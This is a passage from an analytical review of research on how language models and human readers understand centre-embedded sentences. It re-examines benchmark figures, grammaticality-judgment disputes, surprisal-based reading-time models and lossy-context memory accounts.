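The abstract reports median gaps of up to 26.8 points, a much larger figure than 9 points. The 26.8 is for Claude, and Madhusudan and colleagues describe it as the median of 36 gaps, one for each combination of six levels and six question types.

Their results make that description hard to accept. They list Claude's accuracy at each level for the three groups of questions, which gives 18 gaps with an average of 7.7 points and a median of about 2.5. Each group combines two question types in equal numbers, so the average of the 36 gaps for individual question types must also be 7.7. If half of the 36 were at least 26.8, the other half would have to average about −11.5, meaning that Claude did much better on implausible sentences than on plausible ones. They also report gaps averaged over the three models for some question types, and only one of these is reversed,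 by a much smaller amount.

The figure is more likely the difference between the median of all the plausible scores and the median of all the implausible scores. This can be far larger than the typical gap. Suppose a model scores 90, 60 and 30 per cent on three types of question about plausible sentences, and 30, 55 and 30 per cent on the same types about implausible ones. The gaps are 60, 5 and 0 points, so the median gap is 5 points, but the median score drops 30 points, from 60 to 30 per cent.

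Claude's gap averages 22 points on the who-did-what questions, reaching 38 points at level 6, but less than 1 point on each of the other groups. Plausibility therefore strongly affects Claude's answers, but almost entirely on the who-did-what questions, which are the simplest.

Averaged over the three models, the gap is 27.6 points for questions about what a noun did, 15.1 for questions about who acted on it, 5.0 for questions about the number of entities, and only 1.8 for questions such as "What did the entity that was startled do?"

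### When plausibility hurts

On questions about consequences, the models scored 20.4 per cent with implausible sentences and 14.8 per cent with plausible ones, and they did better with implausible sentences at every level of nesting. Madhusudan and colleagues think that familiar associations in the plausible sentences led the models to a plausible but wrong consequence, whereas in the implausible sentences the models had only the chain of events to follow.

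The answer key is another possible explanation. "The dog that the mailman startled barked" doesn't state that the dog barked because the mailman startled it. Someone asked about the consequence of the mailman's involvement could reasonably answer that he startled the dog, but the key requires the barking. Longer chains have more events to choose from. In a realistic story, a model may pick the consequence that makes most sense instead of the one required by the key's fixed rule. When accuracy is as low as 15 to 20 per cent, a disagreement about what the question means could easily produce a difference of 6 points.

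### People and plausibility

Madhusudan and colleagues contrast the models' growing reliance on meaning with a human pilot in which plausibility sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. In the pilot, 24 people each saw one sentence and answered six questions about one of its nouns, with three people per sentence. On plausible sentences they scored 83 per cent at level 1, 67 at level 2, 39 at level 3 and 72 at level 4.

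Each of these percentages is based on 18 answers about a single sentence. The rise at level 4 may mean only that the level-4 sentence happened to be easy, and the changing effect of plausibility may also be due to the particular sentences used. The models' curves are smoother partly because they average over thousands of questions.

Larger studies suggest that people also rely on meaning when grammar becomes difficult. Larkin and Burns's listeners did so at level 2. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (Emura and Sugawara, 2026) tested a similar effect in models by inserting sums between the words of a sentence, as in "The 2 cocktail + blended 3 =". The model had to do the arithmetic and then answer a question about the sentence. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini lost more accuracy on implausible sentences such as "The bartender was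 blended by the cocktail" than on plausible ones. Four other models did as badly when told to ignore the sums, so their errors may have come from the inserted text rather than the arithmetic.

Emura and Sugawara also tested people, whose plausibility gap grew from 2.5 to 6.4 points when they had to do the sums. Only 14 participants remained after screening, too few for a statistical test, and the sentences were not centre-embedded. Still, earlier experiments had found that people under heavy load rely on plausibility, so the pattern in CenterBench may be a similarity between models and people, not a difference as Madhusudan and colleagues suggest.

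### Reasoning before answering

Madhusudan and colleagues ran the same questions on versions of the models that write out a chain of reasoning before answering. For DeepSeek, this version was a separate model, R1. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to who-did-what questions at level 6.

| Model | Plausible, no reasoning | Implausible, no reasoning | Plausible, with reasoning | Implausible, with reasoning |
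|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80.9 | 43.0 | 94.6 | 91.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.6 | 32.7 | 79.1 | 69.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 / R1 | 45.6 | 20.1 | 89.5 | 68.8 |

With reasoning, Claude could report who did what in almost any level-6 sentence, and plausibility hardly affected its accuracy. The gap between plausible and implausible sentences also narrowed for Gemini and, slightly, for DeepSeek. On the causal questions, however, those two models improved more on plausible sentences, so their gap widened. Claude improved slightly more on implausible sentences but still got only about 60 per cent right.

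The written reasoning shows some of the errors in detail. In one implausible level-6 sentence, the bicycle orbits an ambulance and the ambulance cycles around a train. When asked what the bicycle did, Gemini answered "cycled around". Swapping the verbs makes this mistake easy, because "cycled around" suits a bicycle and is right next to the correct verb.

In another sentence, a teacher reads a mailman his rights. In its reasoning, Gemini attributed the act to a police officer and concluded that nobody had read the mailman his rights. It gave no answer. Claude worked outwards from the innermost clause and answered correctly in 601 tokens, the word fragments that models process. DeepSeek also answered correctly, but it used 3,498 tokens and repeatedly revised its conclusions along the way.

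A third case is meant to show models making a simple task hard by overthinking it. In a level-2 sentence, a mayor appoints a judge, the judge questions a lawyer, and the lawyer prepares his case. The question is how many distinct entities the sentence contains, and all the reasoning models answered 4. Madhusudan and colleagues call 4 correct in their discussion, but their answer key has 3 because it leaves out the case. The models' reasoning went back and forth over whether a case is an entity, which is a fair question. Such ambiguity may be one reason reasoning lowered Claude's scores on the structure questions at levels 1 and 2.

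These are selected examples, and Madhusudan and colleagues don't count how often each kind of error occurred. The examples show that the errors happen and that some models can avoid them on the same sentence, but not which error accounts for most of the lost accuracy.

### The same items for people and models

Neither Hardt nor Madhusudan and colleagues tested people on a large scale. In *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) collected 5,380 human answers and compared them with answers from 31 models on the same material. Their 40 level-2 sentences include ones like "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat", followed by the question "Who did the student like?" (the teacher). People answered 32.3 per cent of the level-2 questions correctly, and GPT-5 answered 98 per cent correctly.

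Each participant read two practice items, then one test sentence, and answered one question about it. This prevented the gradual learning that may have helped the students in Milan. The words appeared one at a time, each for 400 milliseconds with a 100-millisecond gap, so nobody could reread earlier words. After the last word, participants had five seconds to answer, and late answers counted as wrong.

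These conditions make the human score hard to interpret. Amouyal and colleagues don't separate late answers from wrong ones. They also tested level-1 sentences such as "The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain", and asked whether the barber climbed the mountain. People got only 36.9 per cent right, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing on yes-or-no questions. In Hardt's survey, people answered 89 per cent of level-1 questions correctly. The time limit or the unfamiliar task probably lowered all the scores, so 32.3 per cent doesn't measure the effect of nesting alone.

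A comparison with an easier version of the same sentence would help. Amouyal and colleagues did have one, a right-branching baseline: "The student liked the teacher that called the man that sat". People did better on it, but the paper gives no human score for this baseline, so the cost of nesting for people remains unknown. For the models it is clear:

| Model | Nested, level 2 (%) | Right-branching (%) |
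|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 33 | 83 |
| Llama 3B | 59 | 80 |
| Llama 11B | 62 | 75 |
| Llama 90B | 88 | 80 |
| Qwen 32B | 69 | 84 |
| o4-mini | 69 | 88 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90 | 88 |
| GPT-5 | 98 | 95 |

Of the 31 models, 24 did worse on the nested version, as people do. The other seven, all among the strongest, did slightly better on it. Amouyal and colleagues describe a "sweet spot" of models that are neither too weak nor too strong to show the human difference, because weak models can fail on both versions and strong ones can succeed on both. The smallest Llama model was already good at the right-branching version, so its low score on the nested version comes from the nesting.

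The prompts included solved examples, some of them level-1 sentences, such as one about a doctor whom a nurse called. None were at level 2, so GPT-5 could not have copied the position of the answer from examples of the same kind. Such copying is the worry about Hardt's results.

The question does allow another shortcut. "The teacher that the student liked" is an unbroken piece of the sentence and an ordinary English phrase, so anyone who understands it can answer without knowing who called the man or who sat. GPT-5's 98 per cent shows that it can read the innermost clause correctly while two others are open, but not that it can finish those two.

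### Reasoning and garden paths

Reasoning helped most of the medium-sized models with the nested sentences. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek's output gained 61 points, and Qwen's 1.7-billion-parameter model gained 35. Qwen's smallest model lost 27, apparently because it was too weak to reason usefully. OpenAI's reasoning models can't be run without reasoning, so Amouyal and colleagues compared low and high effort. GPT-5, already almost perfect, gained nothing from higher effort. Its score of 98 per cent includes some reasoning, while GPT-4.1 reached 90 per cent without any.

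Four of the other structures in the study were garden-path sentences, which lead the reader into a wrong interpretation that later words rule out. An example is "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", where the man seems at first to be hunting the deer. People found them about as hard as the rest, answering 25.8 per cent correctly on garden-path sentences and 32.4 per cent on the others. GPT-5 at low effort scored 46.8 per cent on garden-path sentences and 93.7 per cent on the others.

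Amouyal and colleagues suggest that nesting strains working memory, which models have more of than people do, while garden paths require a reader to discard a wrong interpretation. Lappin explains the models' success at agreement in a similar way. But retention alone can't explain the results for nesting. The whole sentence fits easily into the input of every Llama model, yet the smallest scored 33 per cent and the largest 88, so the larger models must make better use of the words.

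The garden-path scores also depend on debatable answers. The expected answer to "Did the man hunt the deer?" is no, because the sentence doesn't say what he hunted. GPT-5 gave that answer only 32 per cent of the time, but it did no better, at 27 per cent, on the unambiguous version, "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted". Its errors on this question look like reasonable guesses about the story. For two of the other garden-path types, GPT-5 did much better on the unambiguous version, so part of the contrast is real. At high effort, its average on garden-path sentences rises to about 88 per cent and most of the contrast disappears.

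### What the rank correlations measure

Amouyal and colleagues also ranked the seven structures by difficulty for people and for each model. They compared the human and model rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The correlation generally rose with model size and was highest for o4-mini, at 0.93.

This is compatible with the finding that the strongest models are least like people on nested sentences, because a model can put the structures in nearly the human order and still score 40 or 60 points higher on one of them. There are only seven structures, and several have similar human scores, so a few more correct answers could change the order. The correlation also doesn't show whether the same nested sentences are difficult for people and models, because all 40 level-2 sentences count as one item in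 the ranking.

### Why the scores differ

The studies overlap at level 2, so their results can be compared there. The scores from Madhusudan and colleagues are for who-did-what questions only.

| Study | Clause in question | Solved examples | Model | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardt | Innermost | None | GPT-4 | 50 |
| Hardt | Innermost | Five, all level 2 | GPT-4 | 100 |
| Hardt | Next one out | None | GPT-4 | 16.5 |
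| Madhusudan and colleagues | All, plausible | None | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no reasoning | 88.4 |
| Madhusudan and colleagues | All, implausible | None | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no reasoning | 81.8 |
| Madhusudan and colleagues | All, implausible | None | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 93.4 |
| Amouyal and colleagues | Innermost | Simpler sentences | GPT-4.1 | 90 |
| Amouyal and colleagues | Innermost | Simpler sentences | GPT-5, low effort | 98 |

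Little conflict remains at this level. The low scores came from GPT-4 without examples, and the newer models did well without level-2 examples. GPT-4.1's task was also easier than GPT-4's. Amouyal and colleagues named the subject in the question and let the model choose among proposed answers, whereas Hardt's models had to supply both nouns. However, GPT-4 mostly got the subject right and the object wrong, and GPT-4.1 still had to find the object. The word "that", which Hardt left out, may also have helped GPT-4.1, because it marks where each clause begins.

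Performance on CenterBench declines mainly at deeper levels, on causal questions and with implausible verbs. The other two studies tested none of these, except that Hardt included levels 3 and 4. The best evidence that a model can follow deep nesting is Claude's score of 92 per cent with reasoning on implausible level-6 sentences. Those questions cover every noun, so reading the innermost clause is not enough, and guessing from meaning would lead to wrong answers. Claude might still have used the rule that verbs take the nouns in reverse order, because CenterBench, like Hardt's test, uses a single sentence pattern.

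The human scores at level 2 range from 32 per cent under time pressure to 61 and 67 per cent in the two small surveys, neither of which mentions a time limit. None of the studies tested people above level 4. Wherever the truth lies for people, the best models of 2025 are well above it at levels 2 and 3. (Whether such accuracy amounts to what Hardt calls "pure competence" is a separate question.)

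### Drawing the structure, and newer models

Models can also analyse nested sentences explicitly. Beguš, Dabkowski and Rhodes later extended their 2023 study, *Large linguistic models*, to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. They gave four models 30 sentences with one phrase inside another of the same type, including some centre-embedded at levels 1 and 2. The models had to draw each sentence's structure as a tree and add another layer. Three linguistics students judged the results, and o1 drew 87 per cent of the trees correctly, against about 36 per cent for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1.

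Given a level-2 sentence about the prose Nietzsche wrote, o1 produced "The worldview that the prose that the philosopher Nietzsche admired wrote expressed was unprecedented". This is a correct level-3 sentence, although Nietzsche is no longer the author of the prose. All four models were reasonably good at adding a layer, but they differed greatly in drawing a sentence's tree. That skill is separate from comprehension, since most people who understand a level-1 sentence could not draw its tree.

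No one appears to have published a comprehension test of deep nesting on a model released in 2026. Madhusudan and colleagues and Amouyal and colleagues presented their studies at conferences in March and July of that year, but reported results from 2025. The closest newer test is *HypotaxBench* (2026), which asked 27 models to write a single grammatical sentence with clauses nested as deeply as possible. A program measures the depth, and another model checks that the sentence is coherent. Writing such a sentence differs from understanding one because the writer can choose words that make the structure easy to follow.

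## Grammaticality judgments, reading times and models with limited memory

A model may outscore people on comprehension questions and still react differently to nested sentences. Researchers have compared their reactions by asking whether sentences are grammatical and by measuring how long people take to read each word. The grammaticality judgments led to a dispute, during which researchers found that people did no better than guessing on centre-embedded sentences.

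### Asking for a verdict

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, asked three OpenAI models (two versions of GPT-3 and an early ChatGPT), "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" They used 80 sentences, ten for each of eight grammatical phenomena, and asked about each sentence ten times. The models answered "yes" 75 per cent of the time and were right 57 per cent of the time, and none of them did better than chance on the ungrammatical sentences.

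The centre-embedded sentences included complete level-2 sentences and ungrammatical ones, such as one about a stolen trophy that omits the athlete's verb, "won". The models correctly accepted about half of the complete sentences, and Dentella and colleagues infer that they have no command of structural relations between words. But the models accepted three quarters of all sentences, so they evidently treat complete level-2 sentences as worse than average, as most readers do.

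Eighty English speakers judged the same sentences, with ten people assigned to each phenomenon. Overall, they were far better than the models at rejecting ungrammatical sentences. Hu, Mahowald and colleagues pointed out in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (2024) that centre-embedding was an exception, with people judging only 47.1 per cent of those sentences correctly.

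Half of the ten sentences were grammatical and half were not, so accuracy depends only on how often people accepted each kind:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{A_{\text{grammatical}} - A_{\text{ungrammatical}}}{2}$$

*A* is the proportion of sentences of that kind that a judge accepts. An accuracy of 47.1 per cent therefore means that people accepted ungrammatical sentences about 6 percentage points more often than grammatical ones. With ten people and ten sentences, that difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that people could tell the two kinds apart, even with the sentence and the question on the screen together.

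### Comparing probabilities instead

Hu and colleagues then tested the models without asking them the question. They paired each sentence with a near-copy that differed only in the grammatical feature being tested, and checked whether the model gave the grammatical version a higher probability. By this measure, the models scored at or near 100 per cent on every phenomenon except centre-embedding. The difference in surprisal between the two versions also predicted which sentences people would accept, with correlations of −0.74 and −0.67 for the two GPT-3 models.

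The two methods can disagree because answering a question adds steps. The model has to work out what "grammatically correct" means, assess the sentence, and turn the result into a "yes" or a "no". A general preference for "yes" hides what the model has detected about the sentence, as the preference for plural verbs did in the agreement tests. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, notes that most studies of models' behaviour avoid such questions for this reason.

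Probability is an imperfect measure of grammaticality because it also reflects length, rare words and implausible events. Comparing two sentences cancels out these effects only if the sentences differ only in grammaticality. That is impossible when the error is a missing verb, because the complete sentence has an extra word, and every extra word lowers the probability of the whole. The complete sentence can be more probable only if the verb makes the later words predictable enough to more than offset this reduction. The models' poor result on centre-embedding may therefore come partly from comparing total probabilities, and need not have the same cause as the human result.

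In *Reply to Hu et al.* (2024), the original team of Leivada, Günther and Dentella objected to the whole procedure. They argue that grammaticality is a property of single sentences, so a good measure should separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences without comparing them in pairs. The best surprisal threshold they found classified only 58 to 60 per cent of the sentences correctly, about as well as the models had done when asked for judgments.

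This test is unfair to the models, because total surprisal grows with length. Suppose the words of a correct 20-word sentence average 6 bits each and those of a faulty 5-word sentence average 12. The correct sentence totals 120 bits and the faulty one 60, so a threshold on the total gets both wrong. Lappin describes a standard correction, called SLOR:

$$\text{SLOR} = \frac{\log P_{\text{model}}(S) - \log P_{\text{unigram}}(S)}{|S|}$$

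The unigram probability is the probability of the sentence *S* based only on the frequencies of its words, and |*S*| is its length. The score measures how much context helps predict each word, on average. Leivada and colleagues used totals that were not corrected for word frequency or length.

Their other objections are stronger. People never judged the pairs, so Hu and colleagues compared human judgments of single sentences with model preferences between two. Hu and colleagues had also repeated the direct question with the wording the human participants saw, which asked for a C (correct) or an N (not correct). The yes-bias then disappeared in all but the oldest model, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored higher than people across the eight phenomena. But the scoring was too generous in at least one case, because it counted as a correct answer a "C" that was the last letter of an invented sentence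 about meeting "John and Karen C".

Dentella and colleagues had also anticipated the complaint that models may not understand the question. They wrote that if critics can reject any test that works for people as unsuitable for models, no result could refute the claim that models have human-like language. Lampinen's argument about prompts could protect that claim from refutation in the same way. But researchers can test the objection here, because if it is right, models that follow instructions better should also give better grammaticality judgments.

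Later results support this. *Language in Vivo vs. in Silico* (2024) reports that ChatGPT-4 changed its answers to a repeated question less often than ChatGPT-3.5 or Google's Bard did. Lappin also reviews a 2026 study by Jang and colleagues, in which people and models rated normal sentences and sentences damaged by machine translation. Two of the models gave ratings that correlated with the human ratings at 0.88 and 0.84, while their length-corrected probabilities correlated at 0.72 and 0.79. For ordinary sentences, asking a recent model for ratings works at least as well as measuring its probabilities.

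### Models and the missing verb

In 2024 Dentella and four co-authors listed seven sentences that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 had mostly misjudged. One was a complete level-2 sentence, "The patient the nurse the clinic had hired admitted met Jack", and another lacked its middle verb, "The doctor the nurse the clinic had hired met Jack". They gave the answers that grammatical theory requires but no human judgments. In *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*, Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of the sentences from 120 people, on a scale from 1 (fully ungrammatical) to 7 (fully grammatical). They also asked OpenAI's GPT-4o about reworded versions.

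| Sentence | People | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, asked to rate as a professional linguist would |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1.44 | 3 | 7 |
| Middle verb missing | 1.71 | 5 | 7 |

Goldberg and colleagues conclude that people recognise the second sentence, which lacks a verb, as ungrammatical. The ratings don't support that, because people rated the grammatical sentence even lower. GPT-4o also preferred the incomplete sentence, and by a larger margin. In the role of a "linguist", it gave both sentences full marks, calling the incomplete one "grammatical, just complex". This answer followed the theoretical view that nesting is always allowed but overlooked the missing verb.

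The published version, Rakshit, Hu and colleagues' *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements as Well or Better* (2026), varies the instructions further. With a neutral question, GPT-4o's ratings of the seven sentences correlated with people's at 0.60. When it was told to answer as a linguist who studies language in use, the correlation rose to 0.89. When told to answer as an expert in formal syntax, it agreed with grammatical theory on five of the seven, as did the newer GPT-5.1. Correlations over seven sentences are rough, but the shift with the instructions is large, so such a model's judgments depend partly on whose judgment it is told to give.

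Hardt ran a larger test of the missing verb, asking GPT-4 whether each of 200 sentences was grammatical. Half were complete and half had one verb removed. The table shows the percentage of correct judgments. Each figure in brackets is the difference between GPT-4's acceptance rates for complete and incomplete sentences, calculated from that percentage using the formula above.

| Examples in the prompt | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
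|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.5 (−19) | 41.0 (−18) | 49.5 (−1) |
| 5 | 48.5 (−3) | 52.5 (+5) | 46.0 (−8) |
| 10 | 83.5 (+67) | 66.5 (+33) | 59.0 (+18) |

Guessing would give between 43 and 57 per cent in 95 out of 100 such tests, so GPT-4's results without examples at levels 2 and 3 were unlikely to be due to guessing. It accepted the incomplete sentences more often than the complete ones, as many English readers do. It needed ten examples to do clearly better than chance.

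It is unclear what GPT-4 learned from the ten examples. As in Hardt's comprehension tests, the examples are at the same level as the test sentence, so the incomplete sentences always have one fewer transitive verb than the complete ones. At level 2, a model could succeed by accepting sentences with two transitive verbs and rejecting those with one. The gain from the examples shrinks with depth, which fits this explanation because four verbs are harder to tell from three than two are from one. But it fits a real difficulty with deep structure equally well.

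### Which verb a model expects

Surprisal at each verb gives a more detailed measure of a model's predictions. The recurrent network of Frank and colleagues, for example, assigned higher surprisal to sentences with a missing verb than to complete sentences in Dutch, but lower surprisal in English. Wilcox, Levy and Futrell (2019), in *Hierarchical Representation in Neural Language Models*, tested a more basic ability, whether a model predicts the right verbs in the right order in level-1 sentences. They compared "The diamond that the thief stole glittered" with "The diamond that the thief glittered stole". A model that links each noun to its own verb should assign higher surprisal to the second order.

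They tested 40 such items on two LSTMs and an early transformer with 0.8 billion parameters. One of the LSTMs was the English network in which Lakretz and colleagues had found number units. All three models assigned the wrong order a lower probability. A simpler model that predicts each word from the previous four showed no reliable effect. Lengthening the inner clause with "in the black mask" did not significantly weaken the effect in the transformer or the smaller LSTM.

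Most of the effect came from the second verb. After "The diamond that the thief", the models gave "stole" and "glittered" about the same probability. They strongly predicted "glittered" only after "stole". Wilcox and colleagues take this as evidence of something like a stack, which holds the prediction of the diamond's verb until the inner clause ends.

The equal odds at the first verb count against that reading. A working stack would have set the diamond aside while the thief's clause was open, giving "stole" much higher odds. The effect at the second verb may also have another cause. "The diamond that the thief glittered" is already ungrammatical, because "glittered" can't take the diamond as its object, and any continuation of an ungrammatical sentence may be harder for a model to predict. The models clearly use more than the last few words, but the experiment doesn't establish how they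 store the outer noun.

*Evaluating the Linguistic Competence of Large Language Models* (Wang, 2025) measured the surprisal of GPT-2 and Google's Gemma 2 on grammatical and ungrammatical centre-embedded sentences. Both models distinguished the two kinds by degree, while native speakers distinguished them sharply. Wang argues that the models confuse rare constructions with ungrammatical ones. But anything rare has low probability, and therefore high surprisal, by definition, so the problem may lie more in using surprisal to measure grammaticality than in the two models.

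### Fitting surprisal to reading times

To compare surprisal with reading, researchers record how long people spend on each word of a text and fit an equation such as

$$\text{time} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \times \text{surprisal} + \beta_2 \times \text{length} + \beta_3 \times \text{log frequency} + \text{error}$$

The coefficient β<sub>1</sub> converts bits into milliseconds. If it is 4, a word with 10 bits of surprisal should take 36 milliseconds longer than an equally long and equally common word with 1 bit. Many studies add the same quantities for the previous word, because a delay often shows up one word late. A model's fit is how much the equation's predictions improve when its surprisal values are included. It measures how closely changes in surprisal from word to word match changes in reading time, so predicting the next word correctly more often doesn't by itself improve a model's fit.

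Among small models, better language models fit reading times better, but beyond a certain point the trend reverses. Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler reported in 2023 that surprisal from transformers fits reading times best after about two billion words and word fragments of training, a tiny amount by current standards. In a second paper that year, they found that among trained models of the same family, the larger ones fitted worse. In particular, surprisal from the larger models underestimated how long people spend on names. A model trained on enormous amounts of text can often predict the surname after a first name when a reader who has never heard of the person can't.

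In 2025, Oh and Tal Linzen called large models superhuman at predicting text and identified two advantages the models have, knowledge from training and memory for the current text. Following them, Lappin also uses memory for the current text to explain the models' success at agreement. People gain a lot from access to earlier words too. In Rakshit and colleagues' main experiment, which used short puzzle-like statements without deep nesting, people answered 85 per cent of questions correctly when they could look back at the statements and 73 per cent when they could not.

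Memory for the text matters most in nested sentences. A level-2 sentence becomes surprising as it gets deeper because such nesting is rare, but after two embedded clauses, a reader with perfect memory should expect the main verb. Plain surprisal therefore predicts that the main verb will be easy to read, but English readers slow down there.

### Surprisal from a faulty memory

In 2020 Richard Futrell, Edward Gibson and Roger Levy proposed lossy-context surprisal, which keeps the idea that people slow down at unexpected words but bases the expectation on an imperfect memory of the sentence. Hahn, Futrell and colleagues (2022), in *A resource-rational model of human processing of recursive linguistic structure*, turned this into a working model that makes predictions for any English sentence. If *w* is the next word and *c′* is what remains in memory, the difficulty of *w* is

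$$-\log P(w \mid c') = -\log \sum_{c} P(w \mid c)\,P(c \mid c')$$

The sum runs over every context *c* that the reader might have read. $P(c \mid c')$ is how likely that context is, given the remaining fragments and the statistics of English, and $P(w \mid c)$ is how likely the next word is after that context.

"The report that the doctor annoyed the patient" needs another verb phrase, such as "was surprising". A reader who has forgotten the word "that" may think the sentence began "The report by the doctor annoyed the patient", which is already complete. If another verb has a probability of 0.8 after the true context and 0.01 after the false one, its surprisal is 0.3 bits for a reader with perfect memory. For a reader who gives the true context only a 20 per cent chance, the verb's probability is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.168, and its surprisal is 2.6 bits.

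Now change "report" to "fact". The word "that" follows "the fact" about 70 per cent of the time in Wikipedia, and "the report" only about 0.7 per cent of the time. The reader can therefore restore a lost "that" much more easily. If the true context now has a 60 per cent chance, the verb's surprisal falls to about 1 bit. (The probabilities in this example are invented, apart from those for "that".)

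In Hahn and colleagues' model, each word has a probability of staying in memory, which depends on the word itself and on how many words have followed it. Rather than setting these probabilities by hand, they adjusted them on Wikipedia text to make the next word as predictable as possible while keeping, on average, no more than a set number of the last 20 words. The model is "resource-rational" in the sense that it makes the best use of a limited memory. It learned to keep recent and rare words and to drop older, common ones like "that", which it can usually restore from the rest. They used GPT-2 for the statistics of English.

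They then tested people with a maze task, in which a reader builds a sentence word by word by choosing between the real next word and one that makes no sense there. They measured the difficulty of the last verb by how long readers took to choose it. The first experiment had 100 participants and the second had 200. The level-2 sentences followed the pattern "The report that the doctor who the diplomat mistrusted annoyed the patient was surprising". In the second experiment, they also swapped "annoyed" for "cured". A report can annoy a patient but can't cure one, so "cured" rules out the false context.

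| Change | Plain surprisal | Integration cost | Hahn and colleagues' model | Readers, experiment 1 | Readers, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 instead of level 1 | Not slower | Slower | Slower | 217 ms slower | 337 ms slower |
| "Fact" instead of "report", nothing embedded | Slower | No effect | Slower | 297 ms slower | 193 ms slower |
| "Fact" instead of "report", levels 1 and 2 | No effect | No effect | Faster | 166 ms faster | 105 ms faster |
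| "Annoyed" instead of "cured" | No effect | No effect | Slower | – | 96 ms slower |

The third row is the most informative because neither older theory predicts it and it reverses the row above. With nothing embedded, "fact" leads readers to expect "that", so an immediate verb surprises them, but inside a nested sentence the same expectation helps them remember where they are. Some of the estimates are imprecise; the 105 milliseconds, for instance, could plausibly be anything from 18 to 194. But the effect appeared in both experiments, and Hahn and colleagues found further evidence for it in earlier reading studies with 501 participants.

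The pattern also depends on which words the model forgets. A model that is equally likely to forget any word, as in the 2020 proposal, reproduces the effect of "fact" but not the effect of depth, while a model that keeps only the last few words reproduces the effect of depth but not the benefit of "fact". The size of the memory matters less, since the human pattern appears when the model keeps about 5 to 16 of the 20 words. With more words the model behaves like plain surprisal, and with fewer its predictions for nested sentences become flat. The results in the table's fourth column use an average of 10 words.

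### From lost words to the missing verb

The same account applies to the missing-verb illusion. Zhang and Gibson (2026), in *Noisy memory encoding explains negative polarity illusions*, call it the best current explanation. If a reader of the apartment sentence remembers the first "that" as "of", the sentence becomes "The apartment of the maid who the service had sent over was well decorated". This is grammatical with only two verbs, so the reader doesn't notice that one is missing. The account also explains why English readers slow down on the complete sentence, since its third verb has no place in the version they remember.

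Futrell, Gibson and Levy used lossy-context surprisal to explain the difference between English and German. In English relative clauses, the verb usually comes early, as in "the maid who cleaned the apartment". A reader with an imperfect memory of the sentence therefore tends to reconstruct a common pattern in which the verb has already appeared. In German, the verb comes last in every relative clause, so a reconstructed clause still needs its verb. Christiansen and Chater (2015), in *The language faculty that wasn't*, had objected that memory limits could explain such differences only if speakers of different languages had biologically different memories. On the lossy-context account, speakers can have the same kind of memory, because what they reconstruct depends on the language they are reading. This also fits Frank and colleagues' finding that Dutch readers failed to notice a missing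 verb only in English.

German speakers also sometimes leave out verbs, however. Hahn and colleagues asked people to finish sentences such as "The report that the doctor who the diplomat…" and counted how often they supplied too few verbs. In English, Spanish and German, people did so more often after nouns like "report" than after nouns like "fact". The German sentences were embedded in one more clause ("Klaus said that…"), which makes them about as hard as the English ones. The reading-time model covers only English, so the explanation of the German and Dutch reading times still rests on the general argument.

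Zhang and Gibson used another illusion to test the idea that readers mix up small words. The word "ever" normally needs a negative word in its own clause, as in "No student has ever been to Antarctica". In "Many authors that few critics recommended have ever received acknowledgment", the negative word "few" is in the wrong clause. If readers confuse "many" and "few", they may remember a sentence that began with "few" and accept it. They should confuse similar words most often. In six experiments with about 50 participants each, only the two most similar pairs, "few" with "many" and "few" with "most", produced the illusion. Participants had as much time as they wanted, so haste was not the cause. The test sentences were level-1 and had all their verbs, so the results support the mechanism but don't test it on deep nesting.

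Hahn and colleagues did not test competition between similar nouns, which cue-based retrieval explains well. Their model stores a list of words, whereas people often remember what a passage meant after forgetting its wording.

### Less memory or an earlier layer

Forgetting can also be built into a network's design. In 2023 William Timkey and Linzen built a recurrent language model with a single attention head, so at each word it could look back in only one way. GPT-2 has many heads working in parallel. The single-head model showed some of the interference between similar nouns that people show. A limit on retrieval may therefore account for interference that Hahn and colleagues' limit on storage leaves out.

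Other studies leave the model's memory unchanged but measure surprisal at earlier layers. A transformer normally predicts the next word from the residual stream after the last layer, but researchers can apply the same final step at an earlier layer to get a provisional prediction. Tatsuki Kuribayashi and co-workers reported in 2025 that surprisal from the inner layers of large models fitted reading times at least as well as surprisal from small models. This suggests that the poor fit of large models comes from measuring surprisal at the last layer. *What Shapes Brain Alignment of Large Language Models during Dialogue?* (2026) reported a similar pattern in brain recordings. The activity of three language models best matched the brain activity of people in conversation at intermediate layers.

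These findings concern language in general, and nested sentences would be a harder test of them. An early layer makes cruder predictions than the last one, but it can still use every word so far. If people slow down because they have forgotten the word "that", surprisal from an early layer shouldn't be lower at the last verb when the sentence has "fact" instead of "report". If it is lower, the advantage for "fact" can arise without forgetting. Choosing the best of several dozen layers also makes a good fit easier to get, so researchers would have to choose the layer before the test.

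GPT-4 preferred Hardt's sentences with a missing verb to the complete ones, even though it had every word available. A model can therefore reproduce the human illusion for some reason other than losing words from memory.

In Hahn and colleagues' model, the human pattern of reading times at the last verb comes from the forgetting, and GPT-2 with its full context doesn't produce it. The match is therefore not evidence that transformers read as people do. But GPT-2's weights are the same with and without the forgetting, so what it has learned about English is compatible with human behaviour once the memory is smaller. Miller and Chomsky wanted a model that has the general rules, fails for lack of working space, and improves as soon as it gets more. Hahn and colleagues' model does improve in this way, although they have to refit the pattern of forgetting for each size of memory. Reading times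 at levels 1 and 2 cannot settle whether GPT-2 has general rules for nesting or only statistics that work at those levels.

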